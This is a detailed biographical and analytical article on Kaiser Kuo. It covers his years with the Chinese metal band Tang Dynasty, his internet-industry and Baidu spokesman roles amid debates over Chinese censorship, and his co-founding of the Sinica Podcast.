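# Kaiser Kuo's career: Tang Dynasty, Baidu and the Sinica Podcast

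## How did Kaiser Kuo come to co-found Tang Dynasty, and why did he leave it?

Kaiser Kuo is a Chinese American musician, writer and podcaster, born in New York State in 1966. He co-founded Tang Dynasty in Beijing in 1989. The Meridian International Center, an American cultural-exchange organisation, describes it as the first heavy metal band in China. After leaving the band in 1999, he worked in China's internet industry as an editor, technology journalist and publicist, and from 2010 to 2016 he was director of international communications at Baidu, the country's largest search company. He and Jeremy Goldkorn, a fellow Beijing expatriate, started the Sinica Podcast, an English-language programme on Chinese current affairs, in 2010. The Asia Society's *It Is Not Always Just About High-Level Politics* gives the start date as April 1. Kuo moved back to the United States in 2016 to work on the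 podcast full time, and he still hosts it.

Most of the information about Kuo's years in music comes from Kuo himself. The fullest account is the first-person one he gave in 2020 for the South China Morning Post's *How Kaiser Kuo became a leading player in China podcasting*. Dates and album credits from other sources support its outline but correct it in places.

### From Arizona to Beijing

Kuo's parents both came from prominent families tied to the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party, and their families left mainland China for Taiwan as the Communists neared victory in the civil war. The two met as students in Ohio. Kuo says they raised their children on stories of China's past greatness and its miseries, which gave him "a personal sense of a stake in China's future". When he was 12, the family moved to Tucson, Arizona, where the neighbourhood children listened to Kiss and Led Zeppelin. He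 traces his musical ambition to a record by Yes, the British progressive rock band, that a friend's older brother played him there.

Kuo first saw China in 1981, on a family trip, and found it shoddy and ramshackle. His brothers complained about the food and the heat, but he made a point of never complaining, partly to show them up, and his parents afterwards indulged any interest he took in the country. By the next family visit, in 1986, he was majoring in political science at the University of California, Berkeley. China had changed so much since his first trip that he turned his studies towards it.

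During the 1986 trip, Kuo's father met an official who ran a youth cultural exchange association in Shanghai, and the association invited Kuo's college band, Freefall, to perform in China in 1987. The band's drummer was Andrew Szabo, whom the university had made Kuo's roommate because both listed Rush, Yes and Led Zeppelin as their favourite bands. The keyboard player got cold feet, the members quarrelled, and the band broke up. In *Kaiser Kuo (Chunqiu, Tang Dynasty)*, an October 2008 interview with the website DeathMetal.org, Kuo blamed the whole group but otherwise gave the same account, and added that he was left with a burning urge to see what he could make happen in music in China. He went as soon as he graduated, in 1988, officially to study Mandarin at the Beijing Language Institute, though he said his real aim was to find the local musicians.

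### Beijing rock in 1988

There were few to find. Rock had reached a national audience only two years earlier, in May 1986, when Cui Jian, a singer with a background in state orchestras, talked his way into singing a solo, "Nothing to My Name", at a televised charity concert in Beijing. Tiny Mix Tapes' *100 Flowers*, a history of underground Chinese music, likens the song's effect to that of the Beatles' appearance on American television. Everyone in Kuo's circle knew Cui's songs and went to his shows.

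Metal had a much smaller following. In *Kaiser Kuo on the Origins of Heavy Metal in China* (Bossons, 2020), Kuo said it arrived on CDs owned by foreign journalists and the children of diplomats, whose Chinese friends copied them onto tapes and passed the tapes around. In 1988 only a handful of people listened to it, and the hardest music they had was Judas Priest and Iron Maiden.

Kuo's path to Tang Dynasty began in a guitar shop, according to his 2009 magazine column, The Beijinger's *Ich Bin Ein Beijinger*. One September afternoon, he and Sean Andrews, a fellow student from Arkansas, visited a music store on Liulichang, a street of antique shops, and the floor manager pressed them to plug in. A crowd of tourists came in to stare. The manager then took the pair to a back office, served them cognac and asked whether they would like to play on stage the following week. An earlier newspaper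 version, the South China Morning Post's *The jam session that changed mainland music history* (2003), differs in minor details. It sets the visit in October, describes a crowd of more than 40 people, mostly in Mao suits, and gives the drink as Chinese white liquor. Both versions include the jam, the offer of a gig and the subsequent introduction to Ding Wu, a singer and guitarist.

Ding was then with Black Panther, which Kuo remembers as a loose group of a dozen or so musicians who covered everything from Cui Jian to Bon Jovi and George Michael. Kuo tried to persuade him to leave, and Ding had his own reason to go because Black Panther gave him too little room for his ideas. Ding brought in a bassist, Zhang Ju, and Szabo came over from the United States to play drums. The four formed Tang Dynasty in February 1989.

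### What Kuo brought to the band

Kuo chose the band's name, and has said he meant it to evoke the cosmopolitanism and openness to foreign things of the historical Tang dynasty (618–907), which many Chinese regard as the high point of their civilisation. He also supplied records, and in the 2008 interview he mentioned the American progressive metal band Queensrÿche as an example of the music he introduced to the others. He had never before tried the mixture of traditional Chinese music and Western metal for which the band became famous. "They changed me as much as I changed them," he said. He gave much of the credit to Ding and to Landy Chang of Rock Records, the Taiwanese company whose mainland label signed the band, for seeing its potential and shaping its direction. Kuo called Chang the band's first producer, but the first album's credits list Chang as supervisor and Jeff Chia as producer.

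It is unclear how much of the band's first album Kuo wrote. In 2020 he said that he wrote much of the material. The album's credits assign nearly all the music to the band collectively and name Kuo alone for one song, "Don't Go Hiding", and for the arrangement of "The Internationale", the socialist anthem, on the version sold abroad. A collective credit doesn't show how much each member wrote, so the credits neither confirm nor refute his claim.

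### June 1989 and the album made without him

In the spring of 1989 the band rehearsed in a space leased to it for recording a film soundtrack. After rehearsals the members went to Tiananmen Square to watch the protests. Cui Jian's "Nothing to My Name" had become the protests' anthem, according to The Spectator's *Tiananmen and the Tang*. Kuo describes himself and his bandmates as "goofy spectators". On the morning of June 3 they left Beijing to play shows in the northeast. The army's assault on the protesters began that night, but Kuo did not learn of the killings until June 7. The musicians contacted the American consulate in Shenyang, which insisted that Kuo leave and put him on a flight to Hong Kong. He had been in a working band for about four months.

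Late that year he began graduate study at the University of Arizona under Allen Whiting, a leading scholar of Chinese foreign policy. He says he was torn between music and scholarship, and for the next several years he studied in Arizona and rejoined the band each summer.

Meanwhile, Ding spent some months travelling in Xinjiang, in China's far west. He returned to Beijing in October 1989, when he and Zhang recruited a new drummer, Zhao Nian, and a new guitarist, Liu Yijun, known as Lao Wu. This line-up recorded Tang Dynasty's first album, *Tang Dynasty*, in September and October 1991. Kuo had come back that summer to make demos with the band, and says he insisted on Ding as lead singer, but he was in Arizona again during the recording.

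Short biographies that describe Kuo as the band's lead guitarist throughout the 1990s are therefore wrong. He did not play on the record that made the band famous, and young Chinese guitarists copied Liu, whom Kuo himself calls China's first guitar hero. ChinaFile's 2016 episode note, *The Kaiser Kuo Exit Interview*, makes a bigger mistake by calling Kuo the "front man", a role that was Ding's. The North Carolina radio station WUNC accurately reported in 2019 that Kuo played guitar with the band "on and off" for ten years.

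### The return and *Epic*

Zhang Ju died in a motorcycle accident in May 1995, shortly before his 25th birthday. Kuo says that Zhang was the only person who could keep Ding and Liu from killing each other. The band stopped writing, and in August 1996 Liu quit over musical differences with Ding. Kuo had returned to China that June at Ding's request, and he took over as lead guitarist within weeks of Liu's departure. With Gu Zhong on bass, the band played its comeback show in Beijing in July 1997 and began writing a second album.

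*Epic*, released in December 1998, is the only Tang Dynasty album on which Kuo plays. Its songs are longer than those on the first album and lean further towards progressive rock, the music he had grown up on. Kuo has said that the band was "utterly unproductive" between 1992 and 1996 and that the music it wrote while he was away was unlistenable, but Zhang told an interviewer in 1995 that the material for a second album was finished. Kuo's verdict is too sweeping, since at least one song from that period, "The Visitor", survived almost unchanged. Kuo also said in 2008 that he never had a hand in lyrics for either of his Chinese bands, but he is credited with both the words and the music of "Your Vision", Tang Dynasty's only song in English.

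The album sold about 400,000 copies, while estimates for the first run from 900,000 to two million, not counting pirated copies. Reviewers were lukewarm, and some fans found Kuo's playing too American or weaker than Liu's. Kuo stands by much of the songwriting and blames the sound, because the band mastered the record itself and did it badly.

### The break of 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five precision-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. According to *This Week in China's History* (2025), a column on Kuo's Sinica site, American officials said that the planners had used an outdated map. They also said that a check against the list of protected sites had failed because the embassy had changed its address several years before. Many Chinese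 did not believe this explanation. According to ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats, protests against the United States broke out across China despite an apology from President Bill Clinton.

Tang Dynasty was then invited to play a "peace concert" in Shenzhen. By Kuo's account, the organisers had built a mock-up of the bombed embassy at one end of the plaza, and he concluded that it was an anti-American rally. When a crew from Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked him about the bombing, he told them he was convinced it had been an accident. When the band went on stage, Ding announced, "The Chinese people will never be bullied by the US," and looked pointedly at Kuo, his American guitarist. Kuo knew then that he would not last in the band. Chronologies of the band date his departure to May or June 1999.

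The account of the Shenzhen scene is Kuo's own, given 21 years later. Histories of the band confirm that he and Ding argued over the bombing, but they do not give Ding's side. Kuo interpreted Ding's look as pointed, but the sentence attributed to Ding expressed a common sentiment in China that month, and another witness might have thought he was addressing the crowd. Kuo says the partnership ended for many reasons and calls the bombing the catalyst. Elsewhere he has cited frequent clashes with Ding's girlfriend at the time.

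The episode fits poorly with what he later said about metal and nationalism. In *Kaiser Kuo (Chunqiu, Tang Dynasty)* he said he had not seen ethnic nationalism in Chinese metal, and argued that asserting Chinese nationalism through such a plainly Western genre would be "a complete contradiction". Others heard Tang Dynasty differently. Publicity for the first album stressed Chinese self-confidence, and the critic Zai Dao praised the band for expressing a longing for a strong and influential China. Kuo's answer is that anti-Western feeling in China is political, not cultural, so musicians with close ties to Western culture can share it without feeling any conflict. This describes Ding in Shenzhen rather well, but in saying it Kuo also concedes that musicians can use a metal stage to make a nationalist statement, whatever the founders meant by the band's name.

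### Spring and Autumn, and the audience that went away

Tang Dynasty carried on with other guitarists and was still headlining stadium shows in March 2001, when Gluckman interviewed Kuo for *Beijing Rocks!*. Kuo was by then an editor at the website ChinaNow.com. That year he co-founded Spring and Autumn (Chunqiu in Chinese), which, like Tang Dynasty, was named after a period of ancient Chinese history and combined traditional heavy metal with Chinese melody. The band recorded one album, which Kuo dates to 2007, though discographies list it under 2006. He never made a living from the band. In a 2013 interview reposted by the China Speakers Bureau, he described both bands as part of a personal mission to build bridges between China and the English-speaking world, and said that his job and children left him less and less time for music.

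By then Chinese metal had long since lost the mass audience of the early 1990s. Kuo mainly blames the musicians, who he says "mostly dropped the ball". He told Bossons that American bands had to put up flyers, open for bad acts and write hundreds of songs before anyone noticed them. In China, three or four decent bands became famous almost immediately, with one album's worth of good material each, and then held back the bands that came after them. He adds that people working hard to get ahead tend to treat music as entertainment, while metal fans want it to be art.

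Kuo attributes almost none of this to the state. In 2008 he said that officials had never troubled him and that the worst a metal band could expect was light censorship of its lyrics. Yet the label had left "The Internationale" off the mainland edition of the first album for political reasons, and the ten-band show in September 2000 that Gluckman reported on was Beijing's first big rock concert in a decade. Such a long gap must have hurt metal bands, which depend on large crowds.

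Money mattered as well, because music sold so cheaply in China that musicians earned very little from records. From the early 1990s street sellers offered *dakou* discs, surplus foreign CDs that record companies had drilled through to make them unsaleable, for about ten yuan each. By 1995 counterfeiters were pressing whole albums, complete with lyric sheets. Kuo has defended this trade for introducing Chinese listeners to Western music at prices they could afford, and for building a market that the complaining companies would later profit from, though by 2008 he thought it had probably gone too far. He told Gluckman that Tang Dynasty's records sold for under two dollars and that the band received 20 to 25 cents a copy, so it could earn a living only by performing. That gave a famous band more reason to tour its old songs than to write new ones, and Tang Dynasty took seven years to follow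 up its first album.

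## What did he do in China's internet industry before and at Baidu?

In 1999, the year he left Tang Dynasty, Kuo became English editor-in-chief of ChinaNow.com, an online guide to several Chinese cities. In Sinica Podcast's *China's Internet at 30* (2024), an essay on his years in the industry, he calls himself "the world's least qualified editor-in-chief". Over the next eleven years he worked for start-ups, a magazine and an advertising agency, and gave talks abroad about the Chinese internet. Baidu then hired him to deal with the foreign press.

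### From ChinaNow to Youku

In a November 2008 interview with the blog 56minus1, *奥美数字战略总监* (2008) ("Ogilvy's director of digital strategy"), Kuo described ChinaNow as a cross between Citysearch, an American listings site, and Salon.com, an American web magazine. He said then that the company shut down in 2001, but in the 2024 essay he gives the year as 2002. The job brought him useful acquaintances. He went to the same conferences, and sometimes the same dinners, as Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu when both were getting started. He also met Victor Koo, an adviser to ChinaNow who later founded the video site Youku.

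After ChinaNow, Kuo wrote about technology for Time and the South China Morning Post, among others. He was also creative director at two mobile-phone services companies, Mobile Internet Games and Linktone, where he devised games, according to Mediamatic's *Kaiser Kuo*. By late 2005 he was China bureau chief of Red Herring, a Silicon Valley magazine about the technology business. Kuo told 56minus1 that he left at the end of 2006, and Campaign Asia's *Kuo leaves Ogilvy* dates his arrival at the advertising agency Ogilvy to January 2007. A speaker biography from the German conference re:publica incorrectly lists him at Red Herring until 2008.

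Ogilvy made him group director of digital strategy for China. Campaign Asia's *Ogilvy China nets rock star for digital* described the job as strengthening digital work across the group and helping to plan its long-term strategy. Kuo, who had never worked in an agency, called himself a digital marketing guy "in theory only". He said he read the industry news, wrote a blog about it, trained colleagues, and met start-ups to judge whether Ogilvy should work with them.

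While Kuo was at Red Herring, Koo raised money from investors without telling them what business he would start, and promised to tell Kuo once he had decided. When Koo said that the company, Youku, would be a video-sharing site, Kuo laughed out loud, because China already had so many of them and bandwidth was expensive. In July 2008 Kuo began consulting for Youku while still at Ogilvy. The company wanted more attention from Western media and multinational advertisers, and it needed someone besides Koo who could do business in English. Kuo left Ogilvy in January 2009 to continue working for Youku. In the 56minus1 interview he picked Youku as "the horse to bet on" in online video. The bias he admitted to in that answer was his friendship with the founders of Tudou, Youku's main rival. He discussed his work for Youku later in the interview.

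During most of these jobs, from 2001 to 2011, he also wrote "Ich Bin Ein Beijinger", a satirical column for the expatriate magazine that's Beijing and its successor, The Beijinger. Just before the 2008 Olympics, he published a mock list of clichés that visiting journalists were forbidden to use. Some readers took it for a serious lecture and were furious, which baffled him.

### The Media08 talk

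*Media08*, a listener's notes on a talk Kuo gave in March 2008, records his standard account of the Chinese internet. China had 210 million users, and he expected it to overtake the United States any day. But only about 15% of its population was online, compared with about 60% in the United States, and he thought China would not get close to the American level for another decade.

Both forecasts proved correct. China passed the United States in number of internet users during 2008, according to the reference article *Internet in China*. In June 2017, MIT Technology Review put the number of Chinese users at 730 million, which the Hoover Institution equated with more than half the population. Nine years after the talk, China was still short of the share that Kuo had given for the United States in 2008. By the mid-2020s, China's share had reached 77.5%.

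Kuo told his audience that they could not understand this market without understanding QQ, which had 86% of China's instant-messaging market. Only 14% of Chinese internet users did not use instant messaging, compared with 61% of Americans. Businesses relied on it too, so he warned foreign managers not to assume that employees who were chatting were idle.

Some of the numbers in the notes are easy to misread. They give QQ 288 million active users in a country with 210 million people online. Kuo explained in a 2010 talk, recorded in *Al Jazeera Unplugged*, that many people held several accounts. The notes also give three billion registered users of bulletin boards, which must be a count of registrations rather than individual people. They compare an average Chinese user aged 32 with an average American aged 42, but in the 56minus1 interview Kuo applied those ages to broadband subscribers, who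 were usually heads of household. The actual users were probably younger.

Kuo's boldest forecast was that China would become a net exporter of intellectual property. He conceded that most Chinese internet companies were copies, and joked that C2C, industry shorthand for "consumer to consumer", stood for "copy to China". He blamed investors, telling 56minus1 that venture capitalists hear so many pitches that they have no time for an unfamiliar idea, so entrepreneurs present themselves as the Chinese version of an American company that already has funding. He had expected this to change once investors ran out of American companies to copy and still had money to spend. By November 2008, with the financial crisis spreading, he thought that less likely, and he called local innovation "the rare exception".

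The notes give no date or measure for the forecast, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. Kuo later said in Nesta's *Journalist and rock star Kaiser Kuo Q&A* that within three or four years Americans had gone from thinking China incapable of real innovation to fearing that it would outdo them. He was sceptical of both views, and neither shows whether China sells more intellectual property than it buys.

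### Advice for foreign companies

Kuo gave foreign companies practical advice on the Chinese internet in *Blogs, Bulletin Boards, and Business*, an article in the January–February 2009 issue of the China Business Review. They tended to start with blogs, which he thought was usually a mistake. Most Chinese blogs were diaries with few readers, and the most popular ones belonged to celebrities and a stock-picker. People discussed brands on bulletin boards, where they could post anonymously. About 80% of China's 1.5 million commercial websites had a bulletin board, and about a third of internet users posted on them routinely. The scandal over the dairy company Sanlu's melamine-tainted infant formula became public after a September 2008 post on one such forum, Tianya.

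Kuo told companies to answer complaints quickly, and compared two cases. In 2006 a foreign computer maker shipped a machine with a slightly different processor from the one it had advertised. It responded slowly to the buyer's complaint and endured weeks of bad publicity before it offered refunds under threat of a lawsuit. In 2008 the actress Sharon Stone, a spokeswoman for Christian Dior, suggested that the Sichuan earthquake was karmic retribution for China's treatment of the Dalai Lama. Dior immediately dropped her from its Chinese marketing, issued an apology from her, and suffered no harm. The comparison gives his advice some support, but Dior also had an easier problem, since it could distance itself from Stone without admitting any fault in its products.

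Kuo also warned against agencies that buried complaints by flooding threads with bland posts under false names. He wrote that company representatives should always identify themselves.

The article describes the internet as China's "first real public sphere", where people could argue openly about a wide range of ideas. Kuo allowed that censorship might be one reason people spent so much of their time online on music, games and videos, since it made the news dull and unreliable. When he spoke to 56minus1, he had emphasised other causes: Chinese users were young, and the Chinese internet had been a consumer product from the start, without an early period when only specialists used it.

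### The argument about censorship

Kuo had planned to challenge the Western media's preoccupation with Chinese censorship at Media08, but he ran out of time. He made the argument elsewhere, most fully in May 2010, in comments quoted in *Inside a censored China* (Winterford, 2010). He distinguished blocking from deletion. The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites at the network level. Chinese search engines, forums and video sites also delete material from their own services, following lists of taboo subjects that ministries send them. Kuo said that foreigners concentrated on the firewall, although few Chinese users wanted to read foreign sites and those who did could get around it with a VPN, a service that reroutes a connection. He argued that deletion affected far more people, and that "when that content is deleted, no proxy or VPN can find it."

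Rebecca MacKinnon, a journalism scholar at the University of Hong Kong, also described Chinese censorship as having two layers, in a talk summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber-ocracy* (2009). Kuo's emphasis on how much Chinese users could say is more open to challenge. An article in Index on Censorship (2008) agreed that users felt liberated, but added that Reporters Without Borders counted 48 "cyber-dissidents" in jail in China. Users who know that a post can lead to prison have reason to avoid some subjects altogether, and a description of censorship as blocking and deletion leaves this out.

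Kuo told Winterford that he opposed internet censorship in most cases and that China's was "entirely un-transparent and arbitrary". But he was in Sydney to argue in a public debate that governments may sometimes censor the internet, and he thought China should relax its controls gradually, for two reasons. The first was that Americans gained their right to free speech when news travelled by horse and few people could read, so they had two centuries to get used to it, whereas China would be lifting its controls with 400 million people already online. The second was the danger of violence. After deadly clashes between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009, the government cut off the region's internet. Kuo said that officials feared reprisals against Uyghurs elsewhere in China, and he thought their motive "not unreasonable".

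The Xinjiang example is weaker than Kuo made it sound. Cutting off the region might have kept inflammatory news from reaching other cities in the first days, but the blackout lasted about six months, as Jeremy Goldkorn recalled in an exchange Kuo quotes in his 2024 essay. Fear of immediate reprisals does not explain a shutdown that long.

The historical argument depends on whether the government is loosening its control. In 2010 Kuo thought it would have no choice, and predicted in his Al Jazeera talk that the growth of the internet would eventually overwhelm the censors. So far the reverse has happened. In the 2024 essay he writes that domestic censorship before 2008 was "almost unimaginably lax" by later standards, and that he remained optimistic until 2012 but has since watched the pressure build behind the dam. He still told a reader on the Sinica Podcast site that year that "some level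 of censorship is prudent and sensible" in China's circumstances. But if people need practice at free debate, they won't become readier for it while the government keeps reducing their opportunities to practice.

Kuo had planned to present this argument at Media08 four months before he started consulting for Youku, which suggests that his opinions did not simply come from his employers. The argument also reflected poorly on Chinese internet companies, since it identified them as the ones deleting content. "We extricate, we redact and we delete," he told Winterford, a month before he joined Baidu, China's largest search engine.

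### Spokesman for Baidu

In January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and that spring it began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site. Baidu, already the market leader, told reporters that it aimed for 79% of the search market by the following year. Kuo joined Baidu in June, according to the China Speakers Bureau. According to Campaign Asia's *Former Ogilvy & Mather veteran Kaiser Kuo joins Baidu*, his first title was director of international media relations, and he reported to the chief financial officer, Jennifer Li. Asia Society's *Kaiser Kuo* places the job within the investor relations group, which makes sense because Baidu's shares traded on Nasdaq and American shareholders learned about the company largely from the foreign press.

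By October he was director of international communications. That month he gave a talk in Hong Kong, which Asia Society's *Behind the Great Firewall* announced, and repeated his argument that the focus on censorship had narrowed foreigners' view of the Chinese internet. When he left Baidu, the Holmes Report's *Baidu's Kaiser Kuo Steps Down And Returns To US* cited the New Yorker writer Evan Osnos, who had once compared him to a traffic cop standing between China and the foreigners trying to understand it.

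In May 2011, eight pro-democracy activists living in New York sued Baidu and the Chinese government in a federal court in Manhattan. They said Baidu kept their writings and videos out of its search results on the state's behalf, including for users in the United States, and that this violated the US Constitution and civil rights laws. They asked for $16 million, or $2 million each. They did not ask Baidu to change its policies, because their lawyer, Stephen Preziosi, thought that would be futile. Fox Business' *Baidu, China Sued in U.S. for Internet Censorship* reported that Kuo declined to comment.

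Baidu's lawyers asked for judgment on the pleadings, a procedure in which the court takes the plaintiffs' facts as true and decides whether the law gives them a claim, so they did not need to deny the censorship. They argued that the First Amendment prevents the government, including the courts, from forcing anyone to publish someone else's speech. Judge Jesse Furman agreed and dismissed the case in March 2014.

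Digital Media Law Project's *Baidu's Political Censorship is Protected by First Amendment, but Raises Broader Issues* sets out Judge Furman's reasoning. The Supreme Court had ruled that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from politicians they criticised, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a private parade include a group whose message they did not want to convey. Furman held that deciding which search results to show, and in what order, is the same kind of choice. Using an algorithm made no difference, he reasoned, because engineers write their judgments into it. He saw no irony in the outcome, since the First Amendment protected Baidu's right to disfavour democracy as much as the activists' right to promote it. The activists' lawyers said they would appeal.

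The ruling treats Baidu as an editor exercising its own judgment, but in 2010 Kuo said that Chinese internet companies deleted material because the state might otherwise seize their servers or shut them down. The difference may not matter legally, because the activists were still asking an American court to punish a publisher for what it left out. But a company that won in New York by invoking editorial freedom would find it hard to argue in Beijing that it had no choice about what to leave out.

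Kuo made an argument similar to that second plea in 2016, in *Kaiser Kuo on Baidu, Foreign Reportage, and the 'Paradoxes' of China*, an Asia Society interview he gave as he prepared to leave the company. He said that Baidu existed to widen what ordinary Chinese users could find out, but that it could not always do this as fully as its staff would like because it "has to work within certain parameters". He cited speech recognition that could follow strong regional accents, teaching materials from the best city schools that Baidu made available in the countryside, and Baidu Post Bar, a forum he considered as important to public debate as the better-known social networks.

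This defence does not answer an objection critics had raised two years earlier. After the New York ruling, a 2014 article in The Conversation argued that newspaper readers learn to recognise an editor's bias, while people using a search engine cannot tell what it has left out. Furman had remarked that anyone unhappy with Baidu could switch to Google or Bing with a click, which was true for the plaintiffs in New York. In China, however, every search engine with servers in the country filtered its results, and people who searched Google for banned words temporarily lost their connection to it. Kuo's examples show that Baidu gave many people more information than they had before, but that does not help someone who takes a censored page of results for a complete one.

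In 2006, Google's Chinese site became the first search engine in China to tell users when it had removed something from their results. China Speakers Bureau's *Kaiser Kuo* reproduces a passage from MIT Technology Review in which Kuo later said that "the Chinese government hated it". His remark supports his point about the limits on companies, and suggests that the notices told users something the government preferred them not to know.

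In a talk after leaving Baidu, Kuo repeated that censorship by China's own internet companies on government orders was much more concerning than the firewall. The Paulson Institute's *An Inside Look at the Chinese Internet* summarises the talk.

### Baidu's move into AI

Kuo was also a spokesman for Baidu's work in artificial intelligence, in which the company was investing heavily, but he had no part in the research. In April 2013, after Chinese media reported that Baidu was developing a headset similar to Google Glass, he confirmed that a prototype called Baidu Eye existed but said that the company might never sell it. *Google Glass gets competition from China's Baidu* (Lee, 2013) quoted his example of a possible use, in which a wearer photographs a celebrity and Baidu searches its database for a matching face. He told The Next Web that Baidu had been working on wearable devices for years,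 but admitted that he and many other employees had not heard of this one until the press reports (*Baidu confirms Google Glass-like 'Baidu Eye' prototype*, 2013).

Kuo had told Lee that the headset would have a small LCD screen, but the prototype Baidu demonstrated in September 2014 had none. He explained to The Next Web (*Baidu shows off Eye, its Google Glass-like wearable*, 2014) that screens "impair vision and tire your eyes easily". The prototype could identify plants and find handbags and clothes for sale online, and Baidu now planned to sell it eventually.

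Such products came out of research in deep learning, a method in which networks of simulated brain cells learn to recognise patterns from large amounts of data. Baidu opened a deep learning lab in Beijing in 2012 and began using the method for voice search that November. This cut recognition errors by a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). It set up a formal institute in 2013, with a small office in Cupertino, California. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found Google's deep learning project, to run its research. It also announced that it planned to spend $300 million over five years to expand its Silicon Valley lab to as many as 200 employees, *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) reported.

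Yong Liu, who had briefly worked at Baidu's first Silicon Valley lab, complained that its 30 or so senior engineers and scientists were all Chinese and said a lab there should hire the best people from everywhere. Kuo did not dispute this, and told MIT Technology Review, "We're making efforts to become a more cosmopolitan company."

Kuo mostly explained what Baidu's technology was for. In 2015, when Baidu was preparing to test a self-driving car, he told the South China Morning Post that the project could bring more people to Baidu's maps, and through them to businesses that served customers offline (*Baidu's Yu Kai talks autonomous cars, artificial intelligence and the future*). The technical claims in that article came from Yu Kai, the head of the deep learning institute. Kuo discussed technical questions at greater length only after he had left Baidu. In September 2016, he and Goldkorn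 interviewed Ng, then still Baidu's chief scientist, about speech recognition, neural networks and self-driving cars for Sinica Podcast's *Andrew Ng on artificial intelligence and startup culture*.

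## How did Sinica begin, and what happened to it at SupChina and The China Project?

Sinica was two months old when Kuo joined Baidu in June 2010, and he hosted it alongside the job for six years. His co-founder, Jeremy Goldkorn, had moved to China from South Africa in 1995. In 2003 Goldkorn founded Danwei, a website that translated articles from the Chinese press and reported on the country's media and internet industries. China later blocked the site, in 2007 according to Goldkorn and in 2009 according to others.

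### Conversations at Popup Chinese

Kuo told the South China Morning Post that the two met in 1997 and became close friends a few years later. In 2010, when both had just bought smartphones, they compared the podcasts they listened to over drinks and found that neither knew of one about China. In *A conversation with Kaiser Kuo (Sinica, SupChina)* (Di Benedetto, 2020), Kuo said he couldn't remember which of them suggested making one.

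They took the idea to David Lancashire, a graduate student whose company, Popup Chinese, taught Mandarin through podcasts. Lancashire had a studio and knew how to distribute a show. He hoped that people interested in Chinese current affairs would sign up for lessons, and Kuo and Goldkorn hoped that his students would listen to the show. They recorded the first episode in Popup Chinese's "makeshift studios" (*Google China and the pullout*, The China Project, 2017). They discussed Google's withdrawal from China with their guest Bill Bishop, a founder of the financial news site MarketWatch who blogged about the country. Kuo says they didn't prepare and just turned on the microphones to see what would happen.

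Notices published at the launch give Kuo a larger role than later accounts do. *Sinica Chinese Podcast*, a post on a forum for learners of Chinese, named him as the host and Goldkorn and Bishop as his guests. Bishop's notice on Sinocism, *Sinica Podcast Series on Google and China*, said Kuo had launched the series. Kuo himself shares the credit for founding it, and the usual format became a loose conversation between him, Goldkorn and one or two guests.

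Many of the guests were foreign correspondents in Beijing. In the summer of 2010 they included Evan Osnos of the New Yorker and Gady Epstein, who discussed what would have happened if the BP oil spill had been in China, according to ChinaFile's *Sinica Podcast* episode list. By late 2013 the guests had also included the American journalist James Fallows and Isabel Hilton, a British journalist whom the BBC and the security services had blacklisted because of her early interest in China, according to ChinaFile.

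In June 2010, less than three months after Sinica launched, a writer for The China Beat (2010), a blog popular with scholars of China, admitted being "addicted" to the show. ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine about China, posted each episode with a short summary and credited the hosts and guests as its authors. Its Sinica page includes episodes from as late as July 2018.

### Kuo's case for context

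Kuo explained the thinking behind the show in a 2016 interview with the Asia Society. He granted that foreign reporting on China had improved, with more correspondents, better Chinese and far more data. But he objected that correspondents saw their job as exposing what governments and companies want hidden. He argued that this works well in a reporter's own country, because readers live there and can see a scandal in proportion to everything else, but that readers abroad have little else to go on. If most of the stories they see are strongly critical, they come to imagine a country with nothing but repression, toxic air and corrupt officials.

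He returned to the argument in 2020, with more emphasis on journalism's constraints. He told Di Benedetto that he did not consider journalists dishonest or biased, but that they lacked the space, time and money to supply context, and that news everywhere favours the unusual. When he read in the New York Times about things going horribly wrong in America, he did not expect to open his window and smell burning tyres, but an American reading about China cannot make the same adjustment.

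But the comparison with domestic journalism also supports the opposite conclusion. If an American newspaper misses a scandal, a local rival will probably find it. In China, as Kuo had explained in 2010, internet companies delete such stories on government orders, so a foreign correspondent may be the only person able to publish one. That makes exposing abuses a more important part of the job in China than in the United States. Kuo did say that the correspondent's mission "has to change", and he thought that one subject, the courageous dissident intellectual, received too much attention. He said that Americans who had read many profiles of dissidents were puzzled when they arrived in China and met educated people who supported the Communist Party or criticised it only mildly. Reporters probably do hear too much from outspoken people, but visitors hear too little criticism, because critics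 who fear trouble have good reason to sound mild in front of a stranger.

A podcast partly avoids this difficulty because it can add context without anyone having to drop a critical story. But Sinica was best known among China-watchers, who needed that context less than the "notional middle American reader" Kuo was worried about.

Kuo wanted that reader to have "cognitive empathy", a term he used in a 2019 essay on the podcast. He means learning enough about another country's history, values and experience to see how the world looks from there, which takes study as well as sympathy. He complained to Di Benedetto that Westerners instead hold China to rigid moral standards and are impatient with explanations. But a reader can understand why a government acts as it does and still condemn it.

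In August 2013 two regular guests took over as hosts for an episode and interviewed Kuo and Goldkorn. David Moser had a background in academic research on China, and Mary Kay Magistad had reported from the country for the radio programme The World. They asked how the hosts saw the show's relationship to scholarship and journalism, and how relevant both still were in a digital age. ChinaFile's *Turning the Tables on Sinica* (2013) described this as holding the hosts to account, though as long-standing guests Moser and Magistad were hardly hostile.

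### A Baidu spokesman among reporters

Kuo's job at Baidu created a conflict of interest by the ordinary standards of journalism, although an open one. Foreign reporters who wanted a comment from the company had to deal with him, and some of Beijing's foreign correspondents were also guests on his podcast. A guest might go easy on Baidu to stay on good terms with him, and he might steer a conversation away from subjects that could embarrass his employer.

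The best evidence that the show did not protect Baidu is an episode from April 2011, in which Epstein and Bishop questioned Kuo on his own programme about accusations that the company had infringed copyright. The accusations came from Chinese authors and publishers, whose attacks had forced Baidu to overhaul at least one of its services. ChinaFile's *Scandal in Baidu and Chongqing* describes the exchange as a grilling. Sinica had also discussed Chinese internet censorship in June 2010, the month Kuo started at Baidu.

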